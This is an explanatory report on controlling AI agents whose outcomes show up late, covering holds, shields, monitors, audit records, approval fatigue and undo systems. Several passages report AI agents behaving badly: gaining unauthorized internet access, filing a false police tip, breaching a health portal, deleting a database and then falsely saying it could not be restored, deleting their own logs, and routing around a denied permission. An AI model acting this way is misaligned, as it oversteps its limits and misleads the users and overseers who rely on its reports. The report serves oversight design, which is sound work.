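Random checks correct the bias from selective investigation, but their results can also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old verdicts alone guarantee nothing about current risk. All the decisions still awaiting a verdict could be right, or all could be wrong, and the bank's records would be identical in both cases. The overseer therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change. In simplified form, Deng's rule lets a machine act alone if

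upper estimate of the error rate + L × average age of the checks ≤ acceptable error rate

where the upper estimate comes from random checks and *L* is the most that the error rate could rise per day.

Suppose the filter company has improved its purchasing agent and will accept mistakes in 1% of orders. It checks 48 orders a day at random, and each check takes two weeks because someone has to inspect the goods. If the error rate can't change, 299 checks without a mistake, about six days' worth of checked orders, give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day and the checks are 20 days old on average, the company has to allow for a rise of 0.4 points, and it needs 498 checks without a mistake. At an average age of 50 days, the allowance equals the whole 1%, and no number of checks is enough.

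Deng simulated the method on three sets of financial records. When the simulation assumed no change over time, the method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of the decisions. People still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, because they checked a random sample of the automated decisions as well as the cases left to them. Fewer checks would reduce the daily work but delay the point at which the machine may act alone.

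### Shielding with old information

Unlike statistics on past orders, a shield can prevent a serious mistake. It is a program that compares each action with a model of the environment and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes shields for information that arrives late. The shield works out every state that is possible now, given the last state it observed and the actions since then, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

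Suppose a robot stands in cell 1 of a warehouse aisle and can move up to three cells to the right in one step. A worker, last seen in cell 6, can move one cell per step in either direction. The robot must not enter or cross a cell that the worker could reach by the end of the step.

| Delay in steps | Where the worker may be now | Where the worker may be after this step | Moves the shield allows |
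|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cell 6 | Cells 5–7 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells |
| 1 | Cells 5–7 | Cells 4–8 | 0, 1 or 2 cells |
| 2 | Cells 4–8 | Cells 3–9 | 0 or 1 cell |
| 3 | Cells 3–9 | Cells 2–10 | None |

With a delay of three steps, the robot has to stand still even if the worker never left cell 6. On an open floor where the worker can also move diagonally, the number of possible positions grows from 1 without delay to 9, 25 and 49 with delays of one, two and three steps.

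Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran a larger version in which a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. Over 2,000 steps, the robot collected 42.5 treasures on average without delay and 26.8 with a three-step delay. The shield's interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0. In a driving simulator, the shield prevented collisions between cars in every scenario they tried, but it made the car brake earlier as the delay grew.

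A shield can also protect a budget if the overseer can specify the worst case. Suppose the filter company's monthly budget is $10,000, its invoices so far total $4,000, and the agent has $500 of orders outstanding at listed prices. If any order might cost ten times its listed price, as the twelve boxes did, as much as $9,000 may already be spent. The shield can allow only another $100 of orders at listed prices. If slower invoicing left $1,000 of orders outstanding, the shield couldn't allow any more.

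These guarantees depend on the model of what can happen next. There is a limit to how fast a worker can walk, but nobody can list everything a customer or a website might do in response to an agent. Longer delays also make the shield harder to compute. For a car approaching pedestrians, the calculation took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

### Checking during the work and reviewing it afterward

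Where a shield is impractical, an overseer can use monitors. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that watch an agent as it acts, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or alert a person. Monitoring is most needed when the stakes are high, when actions are hard to reverse, and when the agent can choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. But it can cost about as much as running the agent, and poorly adjusted monitors can overwhelm people with alerts. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful action.

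A later review can use more evidence and take more time, but it can only prevent the action from being repeated. Anthropic checks actions before they run and also reviews them afterward. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier now looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

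A review of old transcripts can miss incidents if it leaves some transcripts out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, but it left out a set that nobody had realized involved internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth case, from January, in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others as serious.

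The classifier might have stopped the January case at once if it had existed then. But people often learn what to look for only after an incident, and reviewers can then apply that knowledge to old records.

### How long detection and reporting took

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

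Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. Two days after telling the police, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which it said that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable.

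Feedback latency was probably close to zero here. The police had the tip from the first night and Anthropic had the log, but nobody looked at either. A monitor that stopped the model before it submitted any form would have prevented the tip, and a daily search of the logs for submitted forms would have found it the next morning. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

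In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Those dates show only the total delay, about three months. If OpenAI noticed the breach within a day, nearly all of the delay came from reporting, and a legal deadline for notification would have shortened it. If OpenAI noticed only in September, such a deadline would have made little difference, and better monitoring was needed instead.

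### What a record needs to contain

Anthropic could trace the false tip because it had kept the logs. The police had little chance of tracing it, since the model left its name off the form. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) cites European guidelines that require AI systems to be traceable and open to audit. Meeting that requirement when an outcome arrives months later means keeping several things that are easy to lose.

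An identifier has to follow the action's effects all the way to the outcome. The order number on an invoice is enough to trace the twelve boxes. To trace a failed bearing, the number also has to be on the part or in the maintenance log, where the mechanic can find it. If the warehouse keeps bearings from several orders in one unmarked bin, nobody can tell which order the failed one came from.

The record also needs to include what the agent could see when it acted. The supplier may have rewritten the product page by the time the clerk opens the invoice. A saved copy would show whether the agent misread a page that already mentioned boxes of ten or the supplier added that detail later.

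The record should also cover the authority the agent used, including its instructions, permissions and spending limits. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions show that Anthropic had not ruled out form submissions, so correcting the model's judgment would fix only part of the problem.

An agent's version covers its model, prompt and tools. If the company has updated the agent three times since buying the bearing, the fault in the agent may already be gone. If one version turns out to have chosen badly, the company can look up that version's other orders and inspect those bearings before they fail.

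The agent must not be able to alter or delete any of this record, as the Codex agent did with most of its logs. The company must also keep the record for longer than the outcome takes to appear. If it erases logs after 30 days, it won't have them when a bearing fails on day 90 or a customer disputes a card payment on day 120.

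## When should an action be held before it takes effect?

A pre-commitment hold gives someone time to stop a bad order before it takes effect. Good records can help a company trace the order months later, when it may be too late to cancel. To use holds, the company has to decide which orders to hold and for how long.

### A rule for the length of a hold

Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *L* the loss that nobody could recover later, and *c* the cost of waiting per hour. *F*(*h*) is the chance that a person or a program catches a bad action within a hold of *h* hours. The hold is then worth

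value = p × L × F(h) − c × h

less the cost of reviews and false alarms. The first term is the loss that the hold prevents on average. The second is the cost of waiting, which applies to good actions too.

Suppose that reviewers detect bad actions at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that a bad action is still undetected after *h* hours is e^(−λh), so *F*(*h*) = 1 − e^(−λh). Waiting a little longer prevents further loss at a rate of *p* × *L* × λ × e^(−λh) per hour. This rate falls as the hold goes on, and the hold should end when it equals *c*. Solving for *h* gives

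best h = (1/λ) × ln(p × L × λ / c)

If *p* × *L* × λ is no greater than *c*, even the first minute costs more than it saves and no hold pays.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to order a custom-built machine for $50,000, which the maker won't take back, and there is a 1% chance that it is the wrong machine. The company sends the order to its engineers, who would notice a mistake at a rate of 0.5 per hour. Each hour of delay costs $20. The hold with the lowest expected cost is 2 × ln(12.5), or about 5 hours.

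| Length of hold | Bad orders caught | Loss prevented | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | $197 | $20 | $177 |
| 2 hours | 63% | $316 | $40 | $276 |
| 5 hours | 92% | $459 | $100 | $359 |
| 8 hours | 98% | $491 | $160 | $331 |
| 24 hours | Almost 100% | $500 | $480 | $20 |

The company doesn't need to set the hold precisely, since any length between four and seven hours comes within $15 of the best result. The best hold also grows much more slowly than the loss. If the machine cost $5 million, the loss would be a hundred times larger, but the best hold would be about 14 hours, less than three times as long.

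The detection rate, λ, matters much more to the gain. If the engineers rarely read their mail and λ is only 0.05, the best hold is still about four and a half hours, but they catch only 20% of bad orders and the company gains $11.

Reviews and false alarms raise the minimum loss that justifies a hold. Suppose each review costs $30, and the engineers wrongly stop 2% of good orders at a cost of $500 each, or about $10 per order. The net gain on the machine falls to $319, and the minimum loss rises from $4,000 to about $12,600. *L* counts only what the company can't get back, so a $50,000 machine that the maker would buy back for $45,000 has an *L* of $5,000, which is too low to justify a hold.

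### Waiting helps only if something can be learned

The rule assumes that *F* rises during the hold. If a bearing's quality shows only once it is running, the company learns nothing about it by delaying the purchase for a week, so *F* stays flat and the company loses a week for no benefit. With the twelve boxes of filters, the useful evidence is the total on the supplier's order confirmation, which takes a minute to check. Waiting longer adds little because the invoice comes only after the boxes have shipped. A company that sets a hold should therefore be able to name the information it expects to receive in that time and who will look at it.

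Software updates provide some of the best evidence on how fast *F* rises. Most programs depend on code packages that other people publish in public registries, and automatic tools fetch new versions as they appear. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can therefore spread malicious code within minutes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attack in September 2025 on chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The registry removed the malicious versions after about two hours.

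Many tools now wait before they adopt a new release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week, so a seven-day hold would have blocked most of them. GitHub chose a three-day wait for Dependabot, its update tool, to outlast the period when most such attacks are active without leaving projects too far behind. But GitHub acknowledges that the wait does little against a dormant backdoor, because the backdoor does nothing noticeable in those few days.

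*F* also depends on what everyone else does. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a hold works because other people install the new version immediately, get hacked and report the problem. If everybody waited three days, those warnings would disappear. The objection is weaker where automated scanners find the malicious code, since they can examine a package that nobody has installed. The essay proposes that the registry hold every release, let scanners and volunteers examine it, and notify the package's maintainers. Notifying maintainers could be especially effective, because in most of these attacks the whole release is unauthorized, and a maintainer would recognize that immediately.

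Holds range from two hours for extensions to the code editor VS Code to 21 days for automatic upgrades by Snyk, a security company. Seven days is the most common choice, though projects probably didn't calculate it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3% of the general delays in Dependabot settings were exactly seven days. Warnings from programs that check security settings had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. *Package managers need to cool down* reports that one such program, zizmor, by default flags any delay shorter than seven days.

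### Committing a small part first

When the evidence appears only after commitment, the company can use a staged release, committing a small part and watching what happens before deciding about the rest.

Suppose the agent wants to fit a cheaper model of bearing in all 400 of the company's machines. There is a 10% chance that the model is faulty, in which case every bearing fitted costs the company $500. A faulty bearing has a 30% chance of vibrating noticeably in its first week, and a good one always runs quietly. If the company holds the whole order for a week, it learns nothing and still faces an expected loss of 0.1 × 400 × $500, or $20,000. If it fits a few bearings first and stops when any of them vibrates, the results are:

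| Bearings in the first week | Chance of noticing a faulty model | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | $3,570 |
| 10 | 97% | $1,050 |
| 14 | 99% | $830 |
| 40 | Almost 100% | $2,000 |
| 400 | Too late to matter | $20,000 |

The best first batch is 14 bearings. With five, the company too often misses the fault and fits the other 395. With 40, it almost always notices the fault but has already paid for 40 faulty bearings. With 14, the company comes out more than $18,000 ahead, even if the week's delay costs $1,000 in lost savings.

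The first batch has to be typical of the rest. If the agent picks the best-maintained machines, a poor bearing may run quietly there and fail elsewhere, so the company should choose the machines at random. It also has to watch them long enough to catch slower faults, such as the weak seal, or fit the remaining bearings in several batches.

Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has released software in stages for decades. A new package first goes to a branch called "unstable," then moves automatically to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, depending on its urgency and whether it has automated tests. The stable version gets updates through a separate process. People who run "unstable" have chosen to use the newest software, which partly answers the free-rider objection.

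Some actions can't be divided as neatly, but a small trial may still help. Before an agent sends a year's rent to a new account, it can send one dollar and ask the landlord to confirm that it arrived. The custom machine is harder to try out, though the company might find a similar one to rent for a month.

### Who has to act during a hold

The mechanisms differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

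| Mechanism | Who has to act | If nobody acts | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A reviewer, to allow the action | The action waits | Until someone answers |
| Timed release with a veto | An objector, to stop the action | The action goes ahead | 2 hours to 21 days for software updates |
| Card authorization and capture | The seller, to collect the money | The buyer's credit becomes available again | 2 to 30 days |
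| Two-phase commit | Every database involved, to accept the change | The system drops the change | Usually less than a second |
| Escrow | The buyer or a third party, to confirm delivery | The money stays with the third party until a deadline | A month or two for a typical US house sale |
| Time lock | Someone with permission, to run the action after the delay | The action stays on the schedule | 2 days at Compound |
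| Challenge period | A challenger, to dispute a result | The result becomes final | 5 to 7 days |

Approval suits rare actions that could cause large losses, because a missed approval request delays the action instead of causing an accident. Its usefulness depends on the choices the reviewer has. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the agent toolkit LangChain lets the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it. The manager of the filter company could therefore change twelve boxes to two without making the agent start again.

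A timed release with a veto makes less work for reviewers, since they have to respond only when they object. But it treats an absent reviewer the same as a satisfied one. If an agent's orders go through after five hours without an objection, and its reviewers work only on weekdays, all its weekend orders will go through.

In card payments, the seller decides when to collect money held on a customer's card, within a time limit. A hotel can reserve money before a guest arrives and collect, or "capture", it at checkout. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023) limits the hold to 10 days for online purchases that the customer starts, 30 days for hotels, cruise lines and vehicle rental, and 5 days for most other payments. Visa wanted simpler rules to help banks manage the credit they set aside, while some merchants wanted longer holds.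 Payment processors may set shorter limits. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives 7 days for online Visa purchases that the customer starts, and 4 days and 18 hours for those the merchant starts, a limit that leaves time for clearing.

If each box costs $50, the filter supplier could use this gap to capture $100 for two boxes and release the other $500. The buyer can't do this itself, so a card authorization protects it only if the seller cooperates. Stripe is also testing a setting that captures the money automatically about six hours before the authorization expires, so that a seller who does nothing still gets paid.

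Two-phase commit stops a change from taking effect in one database but not in another. Suppose an order has to update both the stock records and the accounts. In the first phase, a coordinating program asks both databases to prepare. Each one saves the change, locks the affected records and replies yes or no. In the second phase, the coordinator tells both to commit if both replied yes, and to cancel if either replied no or failed to answer. If the coordinator crashes between the two phases, a database that replied yes has to keep its records locked until it receives the decision. The procedure can't detect a mistaken order, such as one for twelve boxes instead of two, because both databases will accept either quantity.

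Escrow is more useful against a mistaken purchase because evidence of the mistake can arrive before the supplier is paid. The company pays a third party, the supplier ships the boxes, and the third party pays the supplier once the company has confirmed the delivery. Companies usually use escrow so that neither side has to trust the other to go first, but it also raises *F*, since the clerk can open the boxes while the money is still on hold. However, the company can refuse twelve boxes that match its own order only if the contract allows it.

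Holds are especially important on blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, because most transactions are irreversible. Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, and holders of its token vote on changes to its code. According to OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD integration issue retrospective*, voting starts two days after a proposal and lasts three days, so that people can debate it. A successful proposal then waits in a time lock for two more days, so that investors who don't like the change can withdraw their money. Withdrawing reduces *L* for those investors even if nobody stops the proposal.

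The time lock should also fix which action will run when the delay ends. Hyperlane's *Govern with timelocks* explains that the lock stores a digital fingerprint of the scheduled action, so nobody can substitute a different one. The company's orders need the same protection, because otherwise the agent could change an order after the manager approved it.

Some systems process transactions outside Ethereum, post only the results to it, and treat each result as correct unless someone proves otherwise within a challenge period. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* explains its old minimum of seven days for this period. If attackers controlled most of the computers that add transactions to Ethereum, they could keep out every challenge. People would need about six days to detect this and restart the network without the attackers, and one more day for the challenge itself. L2BEAT then lowered the minimum to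 five days for less mature systems, which don't have to withstand such an attack. One day allows for attackers who pay to keep challenges out, and four allow for network failures. Those four days are eight times the upper limit of 12 hours that Ethereum's founder had proposed based on the worst failures so far.

These figures come from estimates of what has to happen during the wait, which is a better basis than a round number, but configuration errors can still change them. Arbitrum, one of these systems, had a period of about six days and eight hours because it was configured for 13 seconds between Ethereum's blocks of transactions, but the interval had dropped to 12.

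The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Drift shows the risk of relying on approval alone. TRM Labs, a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency, reports that attackers tricked members of Drift's Security Council into signing transactions that looked routine but contained hidden permissions. On March 27, 2026, Drift adopted new settings that required only two of five signatures, with no time lock to delay approved changes. On April 1 the attackers used the signatures to take control and stole about $285 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), they emptied the main vaults within 10 seconds. A two-day time lock would have left time to respond if somebody was watching for unexpected changes.

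### How often people refuse

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The best recent figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), show that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

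In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

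If the engineers checked the $50,000 machine no better than these testers, their approval would prevent $68 of the $500 expected loss, while the five-hour hold in the earlier example would prevent $459. Adding human review to the classifier would also have helped little in the experiment, because people stopped only six commands that the classifier had missed. Together, they would have caught 89.6%.

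The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own code. The classifier still missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, designed to get past it, even after Anthropic improved it. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard against rare dangerous commands.

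People who review finished code show a similar change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. In terms of the hold rule, *h* more than tripled while *F* may well have fallen, because reviewers seem to have spent less time reading the changes even though the changes waited longer in the queue.

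Many users eventually turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information for a sound decision. For example, a request to run a setup script names the script but not the files it will delete.

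One remedy is to ask for approval less often, and about things people can judge. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. The filter company could let a program check routine orders and ask the manager only about unusual ones, describing the effect in plain words, such as "120 filters, a year's supply." It could also occasionally insert a deliberately wrong order and record whether the manager catches it, to estimate *F* from its own reviewers.

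A refusal also has to cover what the agent is trying to do, not just one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents look for another way to do the same thing after a user denies permission, and that one user could no longer tell whether the agent respected the limit they had meant to set. In a case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, but a reviewer's refusal of only the upload would not have.

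### Urgent actions

For an urgent action, the hourly cost of delay, *c*, is large. If each hour of delay on the $50,000 machine cost $250 instead of $20, no hold would be worthwhile. But a hold on all actions also delays urgent repairs. In 2021, a bug caused Compound to pay some users too much of its token, and any fix had to wait at least seven days, according to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site.

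A public hold can increase the danger. In February 2022, OpenZeppelin confirmed a flaw in Compound's market for the digital currency TUSD, which held about $88 million. The normal process would have made a fix public seven days before it took effect, and an attacker could have used it to find the flaw. OpenZeppelin instead asked the company behind TUSD to change its code, and the company did so about 15 hours after their first meeting.

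Separating actions that reduce exposure from those that increase it helps in deciding which to hold. Compound has a Pause Guardian, a group of six trusted people who can suspend certain functions immediately. They can't block withdrawals, and only the full voting process can restart what they have paused, so a mistaken or dishonest pause does limited harm. The filter company could similarly let any clerk suspend the agent immediately but require a manager's approval to restart it.

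Software tools make a similar exception. Dependabot lets security fixes skip the three-day hold. Hex, a package manager for the Elixir programming language, lifts its hold when the version a project already uses has a known security problem, since waiting would keep the project exposed.

### Exemptions and split actions

Permanent exemptions save time, but they tend to grow. Anthropic found that 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to let certain commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent run whatever it writes in Python.

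A list of trusted names has a different weakness. VS Code lets extensions from publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI skip its two-hour delay, but an attacker may target a package because it is popular and trusted, as happened with chalk and debug. Cargo, Rust's package tool, avoids such a list. A developer who needs a new release early has to request that exact version, and Cargo records the choice. The filter company could likewise exempt one order from a hold without exempting the supplier.

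An agent can also avoid a hold, even unintentionally, by splitting a large action into small ones, as with payments just under a regulator's threshold. Suppose it places 100 orders of $500 instead of one of $50,000. Each order has a 1% chance of being bad, so *p* × *L* × λ is $2.50 an hour, well below the $20 cost of waiting. If the mistakes are unrelated, it is right not to hold the orders. But if the agent has misread a catalog that all 100 orders rely on, they will all be bad, and the company faces the same 1% chance of losing $50,000 as with the single order.

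The threshold should therefore apply to the combined total of actions that could share the same mistake, such as all orders to one supplier in a week or everything that came from one instruction. Some bad orders can still go through before the total reaches the threshold, so the company should set the threshold no higher than the loss it can accept.

### Lost speed

Holding actions that don't depend on one another delays them but doesn't reduce how many take effect per hour. If an agent places 40 orders an hour and each is held for five hours, the supplier still receives 40 an hour, starting five hours later. When each action needs the result of the last, the delays add up, so ten steps with a five-hour hold on each would take more than two days.

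The company can usually avoid this by letting the agent do everything reversible first and placing one hold just before the commitment point. The agent can compare suppliers, fill the basket and draft the contract without waiting, and the manager then reviews the finished order. A check at the end isn't enough if the earlier steps have lasting effects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers. Similarly, if an agent emails a confidential drawing to five suppliers to get a quote, the company can't undo the disclosure by rejecting the order.

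Anthropic reports that business customers who use its classifier complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Customers who chose it may already have been more productive, so the classifier's own effect could be smaller.

### Choosing a treatment

The decision depends on four facts about the action. "Reversible" in the table means the company would notice the mistake while it could still undo the action at low cost. A 30-day return period doesn't make a purchase reversible if the fault appears on day 90.

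| Possible loss | Reversible? | Delay before the outcome shows | Evidence before commitment? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Any | Not needed | Let it through and review a sample |
| Small, but many actions could share a mistake | No | Days or longer | Little or none | Limit the total outstanding, with a spend cap or a hold on the whole batch |
| Large | Yes | Shorter than the time left to undo it | Not needed | Let it through and undo it if necessary |
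| Large | No | Any | Yes, at once | Check it automatically, then release it |
| Large | No | Any | Yes, over hours or days | Hold it for the length the rule gives |
| Large | No | Days or weeks | No, but a small part can go first | Release it in stages and watch each one |
| Large | No | Months | No, but a small part gives early signs | Release it in stages, using a surrogate that past cases support |
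| Large | No | Any | No, and it can't be divided | Use escrow or ask for independent approval, and refuse if the expected loss exceeds the benefit |

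## When can undoing an action replace holding it?

A hold delays every action, while undoing is needed only when an action turns out to be wrong. If the filter company could return any mistaken order for a full refund, it could let the agent buy without a hold and send back the mistakes. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for supervising language-model agents this way. They argue that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to judge its code in advance. They accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

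### Restoring an earlier state or compensating

An overseer can undo an action by restoring an earlier state, which engineers call rollback. A database snapshot, for example, is a copy of the data at one moment, and loading it removes every later change. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission. Saved checkpoints reversed the deletion, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), but the agent had wrongly told the customer that this was impossible. An overseer therefore needs to know, without relying on the agent's word, which actions can be undone.

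Unlike a rollback, a compensating action such as a refund leaves traces. After the filter company returns the twelve boxes, its card statement shows both a charge and a refund, and the supplier has to put the boxes back on the shelf.

Restoring an earlier state can destroy other people's work. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about inventory. A supplier has 100 boxes, an agent reserves 12 by mistake, and another customer then reserves 10, which leaves 78. Resetting the figure to 100 would erase the other customer's reservation. Adding back the 12 gives the correct figure of 90.

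Some changes have no such simple opposite, because the right correction depends on what happened between the change and its reversal. If an employee who earns $100 a day gets a mistaken 10% raise and then a deserved $5 raise, the pay is $115. Dividing by 1.1 to undo the first raise gives $104.55, but the employee should be earning $105.

### A trip whose third booking fails

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold up shorter ones that need the same records. To avoid this, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long job into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating step. If step 3 fails, the sequence is

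T₁, T₂, T₃ fails, C₂, C₁

where T₁ is the first step and C₁ the step that compensates for it.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car. With invented prices, the saga might run like this:

| Step | Result | Traveler's cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | The airline charges $400 | $400 |
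| Book the hotel | The hotel charges $300 | $700 |
| Book the car | No car is available | $700 |
| Cancel the hotel | The hotel refunds $260 and keeps a $40 fee | $440 |
| Cancel the flight | The airline refunds $400 | $40 |

The failed car booking changed nothing, so it needs no compensation. The program cancels the other bookings in reverse order because a later one may depend on an earlier one. For example, the hotel might have given the airline's passengers a discount. The program needs the confirmation numbers to cancel the bookings, so it has to log each booking as it happens.

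The traveler has lost $40, and the hotel may have turned away another guest while it held the room. Unlike the changes inside one transaction, the completed steps of a saga are visible to everyone else before the whole job succeeds.

The cancellations can fail too. If the hotel's reply gets lost, the program can't tell whether the hotel processed the cancellation. It can safely resend the request only if the hotel recognizes repeats, for example by a unique number attached to each request. In the experience of Stonebraker and colleagues, error handling takes up 90% of the code for such a job. They also advise putting any step that can't be undone last. A confirmation email to the traveler's client should therefore wait until all three bookings have succeeded.

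### Undo systems for agents

The designer of a saga usually knows the steps in advance, but a language-model agent chooses its own as it works. Software that undoes the agent's actions therefore has to find a compensating action for whatever the agent does.

For calls to outside services, GoEX looks for the reverse action in a list, and if it finds none, it prompts the model to write one. It then records whether the reversal worked. For a database, it can first test the model's proposed reversal on a small imitation database. It can also leave the transaction open until the user confirms the result, which makes the undo reliable but may keep other users waiting. For actions that have no undo, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement," which means limiting the agent's permissions to those whose risks the user can tolerate. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong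 address but refuse to give the agent access to a bank account. GoEX was a design proposal with no benchmark results.

Later systems were tested. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the service and calculates a severity score from its alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is higher afterward, a separate agent undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so the repair stays. In another, it rises from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents.

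*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back. It restores both the files and the agent's working context, then adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the researchers turned off file restoration, the rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. A likely reason is that the agent's restored context described files that had since changed.

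The same mismatch can arise with the outside world, because AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to other companies' services. If an agent pays a supplier and then rewinds to a point before the payment, it may pay again. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found failures of this general kind in all five agent frameworks they examined.

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, logs every call to outside services. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally cancels everything in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no stray bookings in two of three runs. An ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM, an earlier system (Chang and Geng, 2025), succeeded once, though Perera and colleagues had to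 repair its code to run it. With GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the results suggest that agents can't yet be trusted to undo even a short series of bookings.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines undoing with holding. It runs reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones until the rest of the task has succeeded. The researchers tested it on 500 emails that should not have been sent, because the task behind each one failed or became invalid. A plain saga sent 400 of them, since it cannot unsend an email. Returning to a checkpoint and retrying sent 200. Atomix sent none, and it delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled emails, 300 were sent, so the protection depends on correct labels.

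The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works similarly. The agent edits a private copy of the files, and its messages wait in an outbox until the system has checked the task as a whole. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky tasks that its developers constructed, compared with 14 for checks modeled on existing defenses.

The systems differ most in how they treat an action that has no known undo:

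| System | Treatment of an action with no known undo |
|---|---|
| STRATUS | Refuses it, or replaces it with a reversible one, such as moving a file instead of deleting it |
| Atomix and Cordon | Hold it until the task passes its checks |
| GoEX | Relies on limited permissions |
| AgentRewind | Lets it through and can't reverse effects outside the agent's files |
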